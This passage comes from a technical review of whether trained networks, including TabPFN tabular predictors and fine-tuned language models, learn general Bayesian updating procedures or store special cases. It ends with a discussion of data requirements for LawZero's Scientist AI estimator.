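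Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further, a step called *fine-tuning*, to output forces instead of positions, and searched for formulas that matched its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass, so it didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. They conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for different tasks.

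Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026). They repeated the experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. When they left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout to its internal state, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91 on solar systems outside the training range. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and fine-tuning weakened the network's internal representation of speed and distance. The readout from the unchanged network was still off by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula recovered from it contained an inverse-square term plus a residual. Being able to read the force from the network's internal state also doesn't prove that the network uses it to make predictions.

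Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied the number of past positions the network could use. They measured how well a linear readout could recover the force and the shape of the orbit, with 1 as a perfect score.

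| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network is given two positions, its internal state fits Newton's account, in which the force determines the next step. Its predictions are more accurate with 100 positions, but its internal state then fits Kepler's account, in which planets follow ellipses. Continuing an ellipse is also a short rule that covers all these orbits, so a network that fails to find Newton's law has not necessarily learned many special cases.

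Another reason the original data may favour Kepler's account is that half of the sequences recorded positions every six months. A planet at 0.3 times the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun completes about three orbits in that time. Newton's law is short to write down, but using it to predict the planet's next position would require a network to simulate many small steps in a single pass, and a network of fixed depth can perform only a few. With an ellipse, the network could calculate the position directly.

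### What separates the successes from the failures

The breadth of the training data has the clearest effect. Networks learned the general rule after training on about 30 per cent of the modular tasks, or on 50 sentence structures. When the training data had no interrupting clauses, they never learned the correct rule for questions, because nothing in the data favoured it over the shortcut. But breadth wasn't enough in the orbit experiment, which used millions of different solar systems.

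More training can help or hurt generalization. In one set of grammar runs, a subnetwork for the shortcut appeared after about 6,000 steps and one for the correct rule after about 9,000, but the whole network took much longer to follow the correct rule. In modular arithmetic, a six-layer network with 256 training tasks first got better at unseen tasks and then worse, so He and colleagues had to stop training early. In Pythia, one of the language models Nikankin and colleagues studied, arithmetic heuristics were already present at step 23,000, and the researchers found no sign that an algorithm had replaced them by step 143,000.

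None of these experiments isolates the effect of regularization. He and colleagues used a weight decay of 2.0, and Vafa and colleagues used 0.1, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of weight decay.

The computation available to the network also seems to matter. A two-layer network had too few layers, or too few weights, for modular regression. In the orbit experiments, limiting the network to two past positions left it without enough information to fit an ellipse and pushed it towards learning forces. Neither the number of layers nor the number of past positions affects the length of the true rule as a program.

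### Replies on behalf of the argument

A defender can reply that the networks had too little data, or the wrong kind. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives an example where this reply is correct. A circular orbit fits both inverse-square attraction and a spring-like force that grows with distance, so even an endless, noiseless recording of one can't show which law produced it. Researchers can test the reply by adding data that distinguish the rules, and this worked in the grammar experiments.

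The reply is less convincing for the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, because their orbits varied widely enough in size and shape to distinguish the two laws. One part of Newton's formula was hard to infer from the data, because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit. But the researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and after fine-tuning, the forces it predicted still followed the wrong formula.

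Another reply is that the training task didn't require the rule. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. A description that omits details irrelevant to the next move can be shorter than one that includes the whole board, so this result fits a preference for short descriptions. Such a preference may therefore discard information that a different task would need.

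The hardest reply to assess is that program length is the wrong measure, and that the patchwork is simpler *for a transformer*. The 3,200 units for one arithmetic operation in Llama 3 have about 39 million weights, which at 16 bits each take about 125 times as much space as the table of sums. This count doesn't settle the matter, because the same units also process other text and their weights may be compressible. If the defender chooses a measure only after seeing what a network learned, no result can count against the argument. The defender has to choose the measure beforehand, and one option is the local learning coefficient, which is based on how many weight settings near the trained network's work almost as well.

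Researchers could apply this measure to the orbit problem by training one network to use forces and another to fit ellipses, giving both the same architecture and access to 100 past positions. They would compare the two coefficients, then continue training both networks on the same data. If the force network had the lower coefficient, matched the other's accuracy and kept using forces, ordinary training had probably failed to find an available simpler solution. If it shifted towards fitting ellipses despite its lower coefficient and equal accuracy, that would count against the claim that training favours simpler solutions, at least by this measure.

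## How trained tabular predictors and language models update on evidence

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the correct rule and could check a network against it. Nobody can write down the exact posterior map for most systems in everyday use, so the evidence about them is less direct. Predictors for tables of data are the most similar to the toy networks, because many of them also train on simulated datasets from a designed prior. Language models, which train on text, are less similar.

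### A hundred million simulated tables

Suppose a bank has a table with one row per loan and wants to predict the last column, which records whether the borrower repaid. The usual approach is to fit a new model to each table. TabPFN is a transformer that instead takes the whole table as its context, including new loans with the last column blank, and fills in the blanks in one pass without changing its weights.

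In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained the second version of TabPFN entirely on synthetic tables. For each table, a program randomly chooses the number of rows and columns and a graph of causes and effects. It feeds random noise into the variables that have no causes and passes the values along the graph. Each link applies a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise. The program then picks some variables as columns and one as the target, and may distort or delete some values. It hides the target in some rows, and TabPFN learns to predict the hidden values.

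This is the training procedure from the two-coin example, with a random causal graph in place of a random coin. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior prediction, averaged over all graphs that could have produced the table.

Training used around 130 million tables, in about 2 million steps of 64 tables each. Each table has its own graph and random noise, so practically none repeats. The description-length argument's premise of many different cases therefore holds by construction.

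The classifier in TabPFN's second version could not have stored the answers to its training tables. It has 7 million weights, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. At 16 bits each, that is 112 million bits, less than one bit per training table, and each table requires predictions for 128 rows. Storing a list of causal graphs would not help either, since each graph comes up only once.

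That leaves a family formula, a general engine or a patchwork of partial rules, and the counting argument alone doesn't determine which. The program that generates the tables is short compared with the network, but exact enumeration isn't feasible. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which presents a recent group of similar predictors, notes that the exact average is intractable for any realistic prior. A 12-layer network must therefore use some approximation, and the length of that approximation is unknown.

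The first version of TabPFN had 26 million weights and handled up to 1,000 rows of clean numerical data. The second had about a quarter as many weights but handled ten times as many rows, along with categories, missing values and outliers. This suggests that handling a wider range of tables doesn't require a larger network, although the architecture changed too. TabPFN-3 handles up to a million rows and is larger than both, with 53 million weights in its classifier.

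### Real tables and unfamiliar ones

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They scaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees. On regression, the scores were 0.923 and 0.872. TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and outperformed methods tuned for four hours.

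TabPFN-3 extends this lead to larger tables. Prior Labs reports that it won over 80 per cent of its comparisons with tuned ensembles of the leading tree-based methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Older methods remain competitive in some fields, as the title of *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* indicates.

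A procedure learned from random causal graphs thus works on tables of loans and patients. How general that makes the procedure depends on how much the real tables differ from the synthetic ones. In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for four other tabular predictors. They described every table by 21 statistics, such as the share of missing cells and the strength of the relationships between columns. They counted a real table as covered if it was closer to some synthetic table than that synthetic table's fifth-nearest synthetic neighbour was.

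The prior of the predictor TabICLv2 covered 22 of TabArena's 38 classification datasets, while a reconstruction of TabSwift's prior covered none. The predictor with the best coverage also had the best average performance. But after Zhao and colleagues subtracted each predictor's average support, its support for a particular dataset mostly stopped predicting its rank on that dataset. These predictors therefore don't seem to depend on having trained on a close match for each table. The evidence is limited because the 21 statistics used leave out much of what a table contains, and TabICLv2's coverage ranges from 37 to 84 per cent depending on how many neighbours define "close". The comparison also excludes TabPFN, whose generator isn't public.

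We learn more from a failure when we know what the prior lacked. TabPFN-2.5 did well on ordinary sine waves but struggled with fast oscillations. Prior Labs changed the functions in the prior, and TabPFN-3 performs strongly at all frequencies. They also added tasks that require predictions beyond the range of the training rows, and TabPFN-3 can extrapolate in simple cases where most other tabular predictors can't. The developers made both improvements by extending the prior and training a new network.

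TabPFN behaves like a family formula, although its family is far wider than ridge regression's. A general engine could handle new hypotheses given only a description of them, but TabPFN has no input for one. Its failures don't show that it updates badly within its family. If the prior rarely produces fast oscillations, even exact Bayesian inference would treat them as noise until the table had enough rows to show otherwise.

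Tests with unfamiliar noise suggest something similar. Shreshtth and colleagues trained a transformer to estimate 20 regression coefficients from a set of observations with Gaussian noise. On new tasks, its squared error was 0.81 with Gaussian noise, 0.80 with skewed noise and 0.96 with noise that had several peaks. The transformer was impressively robust, but these results aren't evidence that it learned a general inference procedure. The skewed noise never falls below −1, so each observation rules out some coefficient values. A system that was given this fact and could use it should have had a lower error than with Gaussian noise. The transformer's error was about the same, as it would be for a fixed formula similar to least squares.

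Data can also be unfamiliar because the rows to be predicted differ from the labelled rows in the same table. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) gave tabular predictors labelled rows from one group of people and tested them on another. For example, they gave the predictors labelled rows for voters from other regions of the United States and tested them on voters from the South. They measured how well the predictors ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the type of shift. These drops are weak evidence about the form of the posterior map, since any method that assumes all rows follow the same pattern would lose accuracy.

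### Order, later forecasts and narrowing

Some tests of Bayesian updating don't require the correct posterior. They check whether a predictor's forecasts fit together as Bayes' rule requires.

The simplest test is to reorder the data. If every ordering of the observations is equally probable, as with tosses of one coin, the observations are *exchangeable* and their order should not affect the posterior. TabPFN passes this test for rows, but only because its architecture is designed to ignore row order, so the result is no evidence about what training produced.

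The *martingale property* requires the current forecast to equal the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. In the two-coin example, the probability of heads after three heads is 0.741. Another head would raise it to 0.760, and a tail would lower it to 0.686. The weighted average is 0.741 × 0.760 + 0.259 × 0.686 = 0.741, so the property holds. If a network instead moved from 0.741 to 0.80 after a head and 0.70 after a tail, its average next forecast would be about 0.774, and its current forecast would be too low by its own probabilities. This could happen even if the network ignored the order of past tosses.

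A predictor that always gave 0.741 would pass both tests without learning anything, so researchers also check whether uncertainty narrows at the right rate. In ordinary problems with a fixed number of unknowns, quadrupling the data should roughly halve the width of the posterior.

Nagler and Rügamer (2025) report in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* that TabPFN fails the martingale test. They suggest that such networks can also be seen as predictors tuned in advance, rather than as Bayesian. In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) also found signs of what they call subtle departures from the martingale property, but showed that TabPFN's uncertainty is still useful.

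Their method uses TabPFN to extend a table by repeatedly predicting the target for a new row, drawing a value from that prediction and adding the row to the table. The researchers then fit a quantity of interest, such as a regression coefficient, to the extended table. Doing this many times gives a set of estimates, which would be samples from the posterior if TabPFN were exactly Bayesian. The resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and they narrowed as the original table grew. TabPFN therefore seems to update in an approximately Bayesian way, with errors that matter little for estimating these intervals.

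Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, found much larger discrepancies with a different test. In one example, TabPFN-3 predicted a wine's quality from a table with no colour column. The researchers then added the column, predicted the quality as if the wine were red and again as if it were white, and averaged the two predictions, weighted by the model's own probabilities for the two colours. The average should have matched the direct prediction, but it was very different. They found mismatches of this kind for every predictor they tested, on every dataset.

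Such contradictions prove that the predictions differ from the true distribution, under which the two answers always agree, but not that the predictor departs from Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian inference on a small table could also fail this test, because one prediction uses a table without colours and the other a table with them, and the extra column can change what a Bayesian learns about the other columns.

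### Language models and exchangeable data

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes report the best-known negative result for language models. In three experiments, they gave language models exchangeable data and found that the models violated the martingale property and that their uncertainty did not narrow with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

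The martingale violations show only that the models did not treat the data as exchangeable, which is a mistake when the data are exchangeable. A model that generates text token by token assigns a single probability to each possible sequence. After three coin tosses, its implied forecast for the fifth toss therefore equals the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing the fourth. The martingale test compares that average with the forecast for the *fourth* toss, and the two are equal only if the model treats the fourth and fifth tosses alike. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin's bias drifts back towards 0.5 would also fail the test. The models may still have been doing approximate inference with a different prior. Text is a likely source of such a prior, since the order of sentences usually matters.

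Models can do worse on tests that require them to gather evidence. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a language model has to identify a hidden circuit by asking questions. Without special training, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters, 2024) found the right answer in 0.2 per cent of 3,397 attempts and asked the most informative question 30 per cent of the time.

### Training a model to imitate Bayes' rule

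One way to improve a language model that updates poorly is to train it on the answers of a system that updates well. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this with a simulated flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and learns which one the user prefers. The user has a separate hidden weight for each of departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight is one of five values from −1 to 1, so there are at most 5⁴ = 625 possible users. A Bayesian assistant starts with a prior over these weights, updates it after every choice and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

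Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the resulting models, mainly versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, agreed with the assistant 84 per cent of the time, while the version trained on the users' actual choices agreed with it 69 per cent of the time. Without either type of training, the model's agreement was close to the 33 per cent expected by chance.

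This measure favours the model trained to imitate the assistant, but further results suggest that the model learned more than the assistant's most common answers. When it was wrong, it usually leaned towards the assistant's second choice, and it was least reliable where the assistant was nearly undecided. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either trained model's accuracy.

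In theory, training on users' actual choices should teach a model roughly the same updating, just as TabPFN learns posterior predictions without being trained on posteriors. But a user's early choices depend on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, so they are a noisier guide to what the evidence supports. The gap between 84 and 69 per cent therefore probably reflects how much a model can learn from limited training. The gap also weakens the result as support for the description-length argument, because the more successful method trained the model on a Bayesian's answers instead of having it learn the updating rule from users' choices.

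A model that imitates its teacher well doesn't necessarily update well on evidence either. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Llama's dialogues were poor, but the models trained on them predicted their teacher better than the other models predicted theirs, because Llama was the most predictable teacher.

None of these behavioural tests can distinguish between the main forms of the posterior map. A hypothesis list with Bayes' rule passes all of them exactly, and so does a full table with the correct entries. In the flight task, a list of all 625 users, at 64 bits each, takes only 40,000 bits. To tell a list from an algorithm, researchers have to test unfamiliar inputs, such as the regression tasks that lay between training vectors, or look inside the network. For flights, they could add users with a weight of 0.75. A model that held a list would settle on a nearby entry, while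 one that had learned a rule for continuous weights would approach 0.75.

### Looking for the updating mechanism

Research on TabPFN's internals has identified parts of the computation but no complete updating algorithm. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) used *probes*, linear readouts like those in the orbit experiments, to recover intermediate results of a calculation from TabPFN's layers. Probes could also recover the coefficients of the function that generated a table, but a probe fitted on one table failed on others.

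If TabPFN estimated the coefficients and always stored them in the same format, one probe should work for every table. The failure suggests that TabPFN either changes the format or does not use explicit coefficients. It could predict a new row by comparing it with the labelled rows. Kernel regression can work this way, and one form of it is exactly equivalent to ridge regression.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) offers similar evidence. It describes itself as the first study to intervene on the internals of a tabular predictor to find which components cause which computations. The researchers also looked for directions in the internal state that would steer predictions, but those they found did not carry over to new samples. They attribute this to TabPFN's reliance on relations between the rows of the current table.

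In TabPFN-3, comparison between rows is partly built in. Its classifier computes the final probabilities as a weighted average of the labels in the table, with more weight on rows whose internal representations match the new row's. Training determines the representations and the weighting, but the engineers chose the averaging step, so the model learns only part of the map from datasets to posteriors.

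*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports that a trained decoder can extract information about a table's causal graph from TabPFN, mainly from its middle layers. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) gave TabPFN a table in which only two columns were informative, and by the last layer its attention had concentrated on those two. Both results fit the idea that TabPFN infers a table's structure before it predicts, but as with the orbit networks, the network may not use the information that can be read from it.

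Tsvilodub and colleagues tested directly whether the flight models use their beliefs about the user. Probes could decode these beliefs from about layer 15 of 42 onward. The researchers then implanted a belief, such as a strong preference for cheap flights, by averaging the internal states from 500 conversations that supported it and blending this average into the model's state during a new conversation. If the model's recommendation depends on its beliefs, it should change exactly when the implanted belief implies a different flight.

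| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian assistant | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement when an exact formula chooses the flight from the model's beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Correct response to an implanted belief (chance is about 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The imitating model usually responded correctly, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Its choices were about as good as its beliefs allowed, since replacing those choices with an exact calculation barely improved the results. The model trained on users' choices also had useful beliefs, but its choices largely failed to reflect them.

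This is good evidence that the imitating model has something like a posterior and uses it, but how it computes that posterior is less clear. Changing a single layer at a single position had no effect, so the belief is spread across the network. To find out how the model combines evidence, the researchers blocked some of the information flow between positions. Agreement with the Bayesian assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only update round by round, passing its belief forward, and to 0.68 when it could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once. The model therefore seems closer to gathering all the evidence at once, but it doesn't fully follow either procedure.

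## Whether real training data meets the condition

A program generates every table TabPFN trains on, so its developers can ensure that practically none repeat. Web text has no such guarantee. Whether it pushes a network towards a general procedure depends on how many distinct cases it contains, how often they recur, how much structure they share and how much the network could store. The amount the network could store is the easiest of these to estimate.

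### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small transformers on random data. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. After training, they calculated how many bits were needed to encode the sequences using the network's predictions. The reduction from 704 bits per sequence is the amount the network had stored. As the dataset grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

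At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with 100 billion weights can store 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits, or 0.024 bits per token of a 15-trillion-token corpus. If the average token still takes 2 bits to encode once a network has learned the general patterns of the language, the corpus contains 3 × 10¹³ bits, 83 times what the network can store. The network therefore can't store the whole corpus, but it could store about 2.8 billion passages of 64 tokens if it used its weights for nothing else.

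Other experiments give lower capacities. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits per weight for facts that a network has seen 1,000 times each. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on a different family of small transformers and found about 0.78 bits per weight. The figure depends on the set-up, but a lower capacity strengthens the conclusion that the network can't store the corpus.

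A network also has to train on data repeatedly to store it. On their largest random dataset, 8 million sequences, Morris and colleagues trained the network on each sequence about 256 times, and it stored only about 55 per cent as much as it did on smaller datasets. They expect longer training would have closed the gap. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. A language model trained only once or a few times on most documents probably stores much less of them than its capacity allows.

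Morris and colleagues then trained networks on real text. Loss on new text began to fall only when the training data exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest this may be because a network that can't store each example separately has to share information between examples. If so, limited capacity can lead a network to learn general patterns even if training has no bias towards short descriptions. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, the networks completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen.

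This result is evidence against the network storing its corpus, but not against it storing a list of hypotheses. Morris and colleagues define generalization as whatever a network has learned about the process that generates the text, as opposed to particular samples of it. Both a stored list of topics and a compact rule for inferring topics would qualify. If each hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, the network with 100 billion weights could store 360 million of them.

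### Repeats, bursts and rare items

Real corpora contain many repeats. FineWeb is a large, deduplicated collection of web pages, yet 1 to 2 per cent of its sequences became duplicates when Morris and colleagues cut them to 64 tokens. At that rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain between two and five billion duplicate sequences, roughly as many as the network could store. The rate may well be higher in a corpus of that size, because each passage has more chances of a match.

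Frequencies in text are also very uneven. Word frequencies roughly follow *Zipf's law*, in which the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, with α close to 1 in natural languages. With 12,800 items and α = 1, the ten most common make up 29 per cent of all occurrences, and the rarest 6,400 make up 7 per cent.

Rare items tend to come in bursts. An unusual surname may be missing from a million documents and then appear twenty times in one. Its first few appearances are evidence about the later ones, so the document works like a small dataset. Parallel structure has a similar effect. Every line of a price list or a table of countries and capitals follows the same template, which a reader can infer from the first few lines. Raventós and colleagues note that large text corpora contain very few examples in the format researchers use to test in-context learning. If training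 on ordinary text produces in-context learning, it must therefore do so mostly through looser patterns such as these.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment on which properties of the data matter. A transformer read eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. The images showed 1,623 characters from many alphabets, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore store the label in its weights or, if the ninth character also appeared among the eight, copy the label from the sequence. In the "bursty" sequences, the ninth character appeared three times among the eight.

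The researchers tested copying with new characters that had randomly assigned labels, and storage with familiar characters that were absent from the context. Copying increased and storage decreased when the data had more bursty sequences or more characters. The number of characters ranged from 100 to 12,800, and the researchers reached the higher number by rotating and flipping the images. Copying emerged only when the data had both bursts and many rare characters.

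In these runs, all characters were equally common, and no network was good at both copying and storage. Chan and colleagues then gave the characters Zipf frequencies with exponent α. With α = 1, a single network copied labels for new characters and memorized the labels of the ten most common ones. No network memorized the labels of the rare characters at any value of α. With a much steeper skew, the network stopped copying.

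The experiment shows that skewed data can produce both storage and a procedure, but copying a label is a very simple procedure, so the experiment doesn't show that such data produces Bayesian updating. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights never learned to copy from the same data, even though they can reuse their weights in a loop. Transformers can look back directly at earlier items, which probably makes copying much easier to learn.

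### Why skewed data favours a mixture

The crossover inequality compares a complete list with a formula, but a network can also store some cases and not others. As with exceptions to a rule, an entry of b bits is worth storing if

nδ > b,

where n is the number of times the case occurs and δ is the number of bits the stored entry saves each time, compared with using the general procedure.

Suppose there are 12,800 cases, and storing an entry for a case takes 100 bits and saves one bit each time the case occurs. A case is then worth storing if it occurs more than 100 times. If a million occurrences are spread evenly, each case occurs only about 78 times, so none is worth storing. If they instead follow Zipf's law with α = 1, the case of rank r occurs about 100,000/r times, so about the 1,000 most common cases are worth storing.

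| Total occurrences | Cases worth storing, equal frequencies | Cases worth storing, Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | None | About 1,000, covering 75% of occurrences |
| 2 million | All 12,800 | About 2,000, covering 82% of occurrences |

If all cases are equally frequent, the shortest description switches from pure procedure to pure storage as the data grow, but if frequencies are skewed, it contains both, and more data only changes which cases are stored. New rare cases also keep appearing in text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes a recent theory of how language models acquire knowledge that builds on Zipf's law and on Heaps' law, according to which longer texts keep adding new words, though at a falling rate.

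A stored entry helps only where it gives a better answer than the procedure would. If the context contains plenty of evidence, the two answers are nearly the same and δ is close to zero. Stored entries are most useful when the context contains little evidence, which is also when a prior has the most influence.

The mixture can in fact be the exact posterior map. Suppose 30 per cent of coins are fair, and the rest have a chance of heads that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads, the probability that the coin is fair is

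0.3 × 0.125 / (0.3 × 0.125 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.18.

The family formula predicts heads with probability 0.80 for the other coins, so the correct forecast is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75. A network that computes this needs a stored entry for the fair coin, the formula for the other coins and Bayes' rule to weigh the two. The work on task vectors found that small transformers can hold both a list and a general method.

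For a real corpus, a preference for short descriptions therefore predicts an inference procedure plus stored special cases, and the number of special cases grows with the corpus.

### What counts as one task

All of these calculations depend on a definition of what counts as a case. In the regression experiments, each task is a hidden vector, and the researchers choose how many there are. Text isn't labeled by task. Raventós and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks and measure their diversity, and they leave the right definition of a task to future research. Their threshold of about 2¹⁴ tasks therefore has no known counterpart in text.

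Changing the definition of a task can reverse the conclusion. At 1,000 tokens per document, 15 trillion tokens make 15 billion documents. If every document is its own task, no task recurs, and a list of tasks is never worth storing. If the tasks are a million topics, each topic has 15,000 documents. Suppose a topic takes 10,000 bits to describe and knowing it saves 10 bits per document. Storing the list then reduces the total description length once there are more than 1,000 documents per topic, far fewer than the 15,000 available.

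Both definitions are reasonable, because a document has many hidden properties at once. Billions of other documents share its language, thousands share its topic, and some of its details appear nowhere else. A network could store the languages and topics and infer the details from the context. Whether the corpus has enough tasks may therefore depend on the kind of property.

### Scientist AI

The question of what the data require also arises for Scientist AI, the non-agentic probability estimator that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing at the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the original design. A *world model* generates theories that explain the observations and gives each one a posterior probability. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits in its description. A neural network called the *inference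 machine* then answers questions by approximating the posterior prediction over all the theories.

The paper argues that it takes far fewer bits to describe how the world works than to answer questions about it. For example, the laws of physics are short, but predicting a molecule's properties from them takes simulations that need a lot of computation, or a large network trained to approximate them. The designers therefore expect the world model to be compact and the inference machine to be large, and to become more accurate as it grows. This fits the earlier point that a short prior and likelihood need not give a short posterior map when running time is limited.

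Limited computation also affects which theories the system prefers. If the inference machine can't compute what a theory implies for the data, it will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits. The paper gives this as a reason why the system would use approximate theories from chemistry for large molecules, even though quantum physics is more accurate and more general.

*The Scientist AI*, a more recent non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes two components under different names: an *estimator* that returns probabilities, and a *generator* that proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to assess. Only the estimator has to be neutral, since a misleading argument does little harm if the estimator gives it a low probability. The work is still under way, and LawZero plans to test each component at increasing scale.

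The estimator trains on *contextualized* data, in which claims carry their sources. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain website said so on a certain date, and that record is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. The estimator must still give a probability that the claim is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why someone made it.

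Contextualization turns a thousand copies of one claim into a thousand records with different sources and dates, and a few hypotheses about the world and the people making the claim may explain them all. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn one meaning for a sentence, whether the sentence appears as a fact or as something a person said. Their reason is description length, since a shared meaning compresses the data best and a divergent hidden meaning would take extra bits. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example with paraphrases and contradictions. Such tests seem important because the networks in earlier experiments often failed to find a short rule that was available.

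### One dataset and many queries

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues fix the dataset before training, and the network receives only a statement y and its context x. Adding later observations to the dataset requires another training run. The notation in Bengio's 2025 talk slides, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, could instead suggest a network that accepts any dataset, because the dataset D appears in both the target probability, P(y | x, D), and the network's approximation, Q(y | x, D).

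The network therefore maps many queries to probabilities under a single posterior, rather than many datasets to many posteriors. The first premise of the description-length argument requires accurate posteriors for N different datasets, but N is 1 if the context is empty.

A table of answers is still infeasible. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) points out that even a little natural language can express exponentially many statements. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10³⁰ ten-word strings, and although most are nonsense, the meaningful ones are far too many to list. The counting argument therefore applies to queries and favours some compact way of computing the answers.

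But a compact way of answering queries need not be a way of updating on data. Take the bag with a fair coin and a biased coin, and fix the dataset at three heads. The network can store a single number, the posterior probability of 0.80 for the biased coin. The probability that the next k tosses are all heads is then

0.80 × 0.8ᵏ + 0.20 × 0.5ᵏ.

This answers infinitely many queries without applying Bayes' rule to the original tosses. For a large corpus, the equivalent of the stored 0.80 would be a set of well-supported theories and a method for working out what they imply. A network that stored these could answer a wide range of questions and still be unable to learn from a new dataset.

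The network's limited capacity leads to the same conclusion. A program that applied Bayes' rule to the original records for each query would have to contain those records. Under the earlier assumptions, the records take 83 times more bits than a network with 100 billion weights can hold, so the network has to discard most of the evidence and keep conclusions drawn from it.

### When queries contain evidence

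The many-datasets case can return through the context. The target probability is

P(y | x, D) with D fixed,

so any evidence in x acts as a further dataset, and the posterior from D serves as its prior. Suppose a query about the two coins adds that the next toss was tails. The probability of the biased coin falls from 0.80 to 0.62. To answer correctly for every possible sequence of further tosses, the network needs an updating rule or a table that does the same job.

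A medical version would combine a fixed body of research with the test results of a patient who isn't in it. If a query can contain any combination of 36 yes-or-no findings, a table with an 8-bit answer for each combination takes 5.5 × 10¹¹ bits, more than the network can store. If the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known, a rule that adds up the evidence from each finding needs only a few dozen numbers, so the counting argument is as strong as it was for regression.

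The argument is much weaker if the fixed dataset has already settled the question. If the original data were a thousand heads instead of three, a context would need more than 500 tails to make the fair coin more likely. A network that ignored tails in the context would almost never be wrong. So a query restores the many-datasets case only if it contains evidence about something the dataset leaves open and there are too many possible contexts to store an answer for each.

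Training must also include such queries. The design makes this likely, because the estimator has to judge the generator's proposed statements in light of other statements. Once in use, the system would receive new documents only as context, after contextualization, so its ability to update on them would matter. Under the 2025 plan, the world model also supplies synthetic training examples, much as a program supplies tables to TabPFN. But those examples come from theories that the real data support. If the data support only a few theories, many examples will share the same hypothesis, and a list of hypotheses may be enough.

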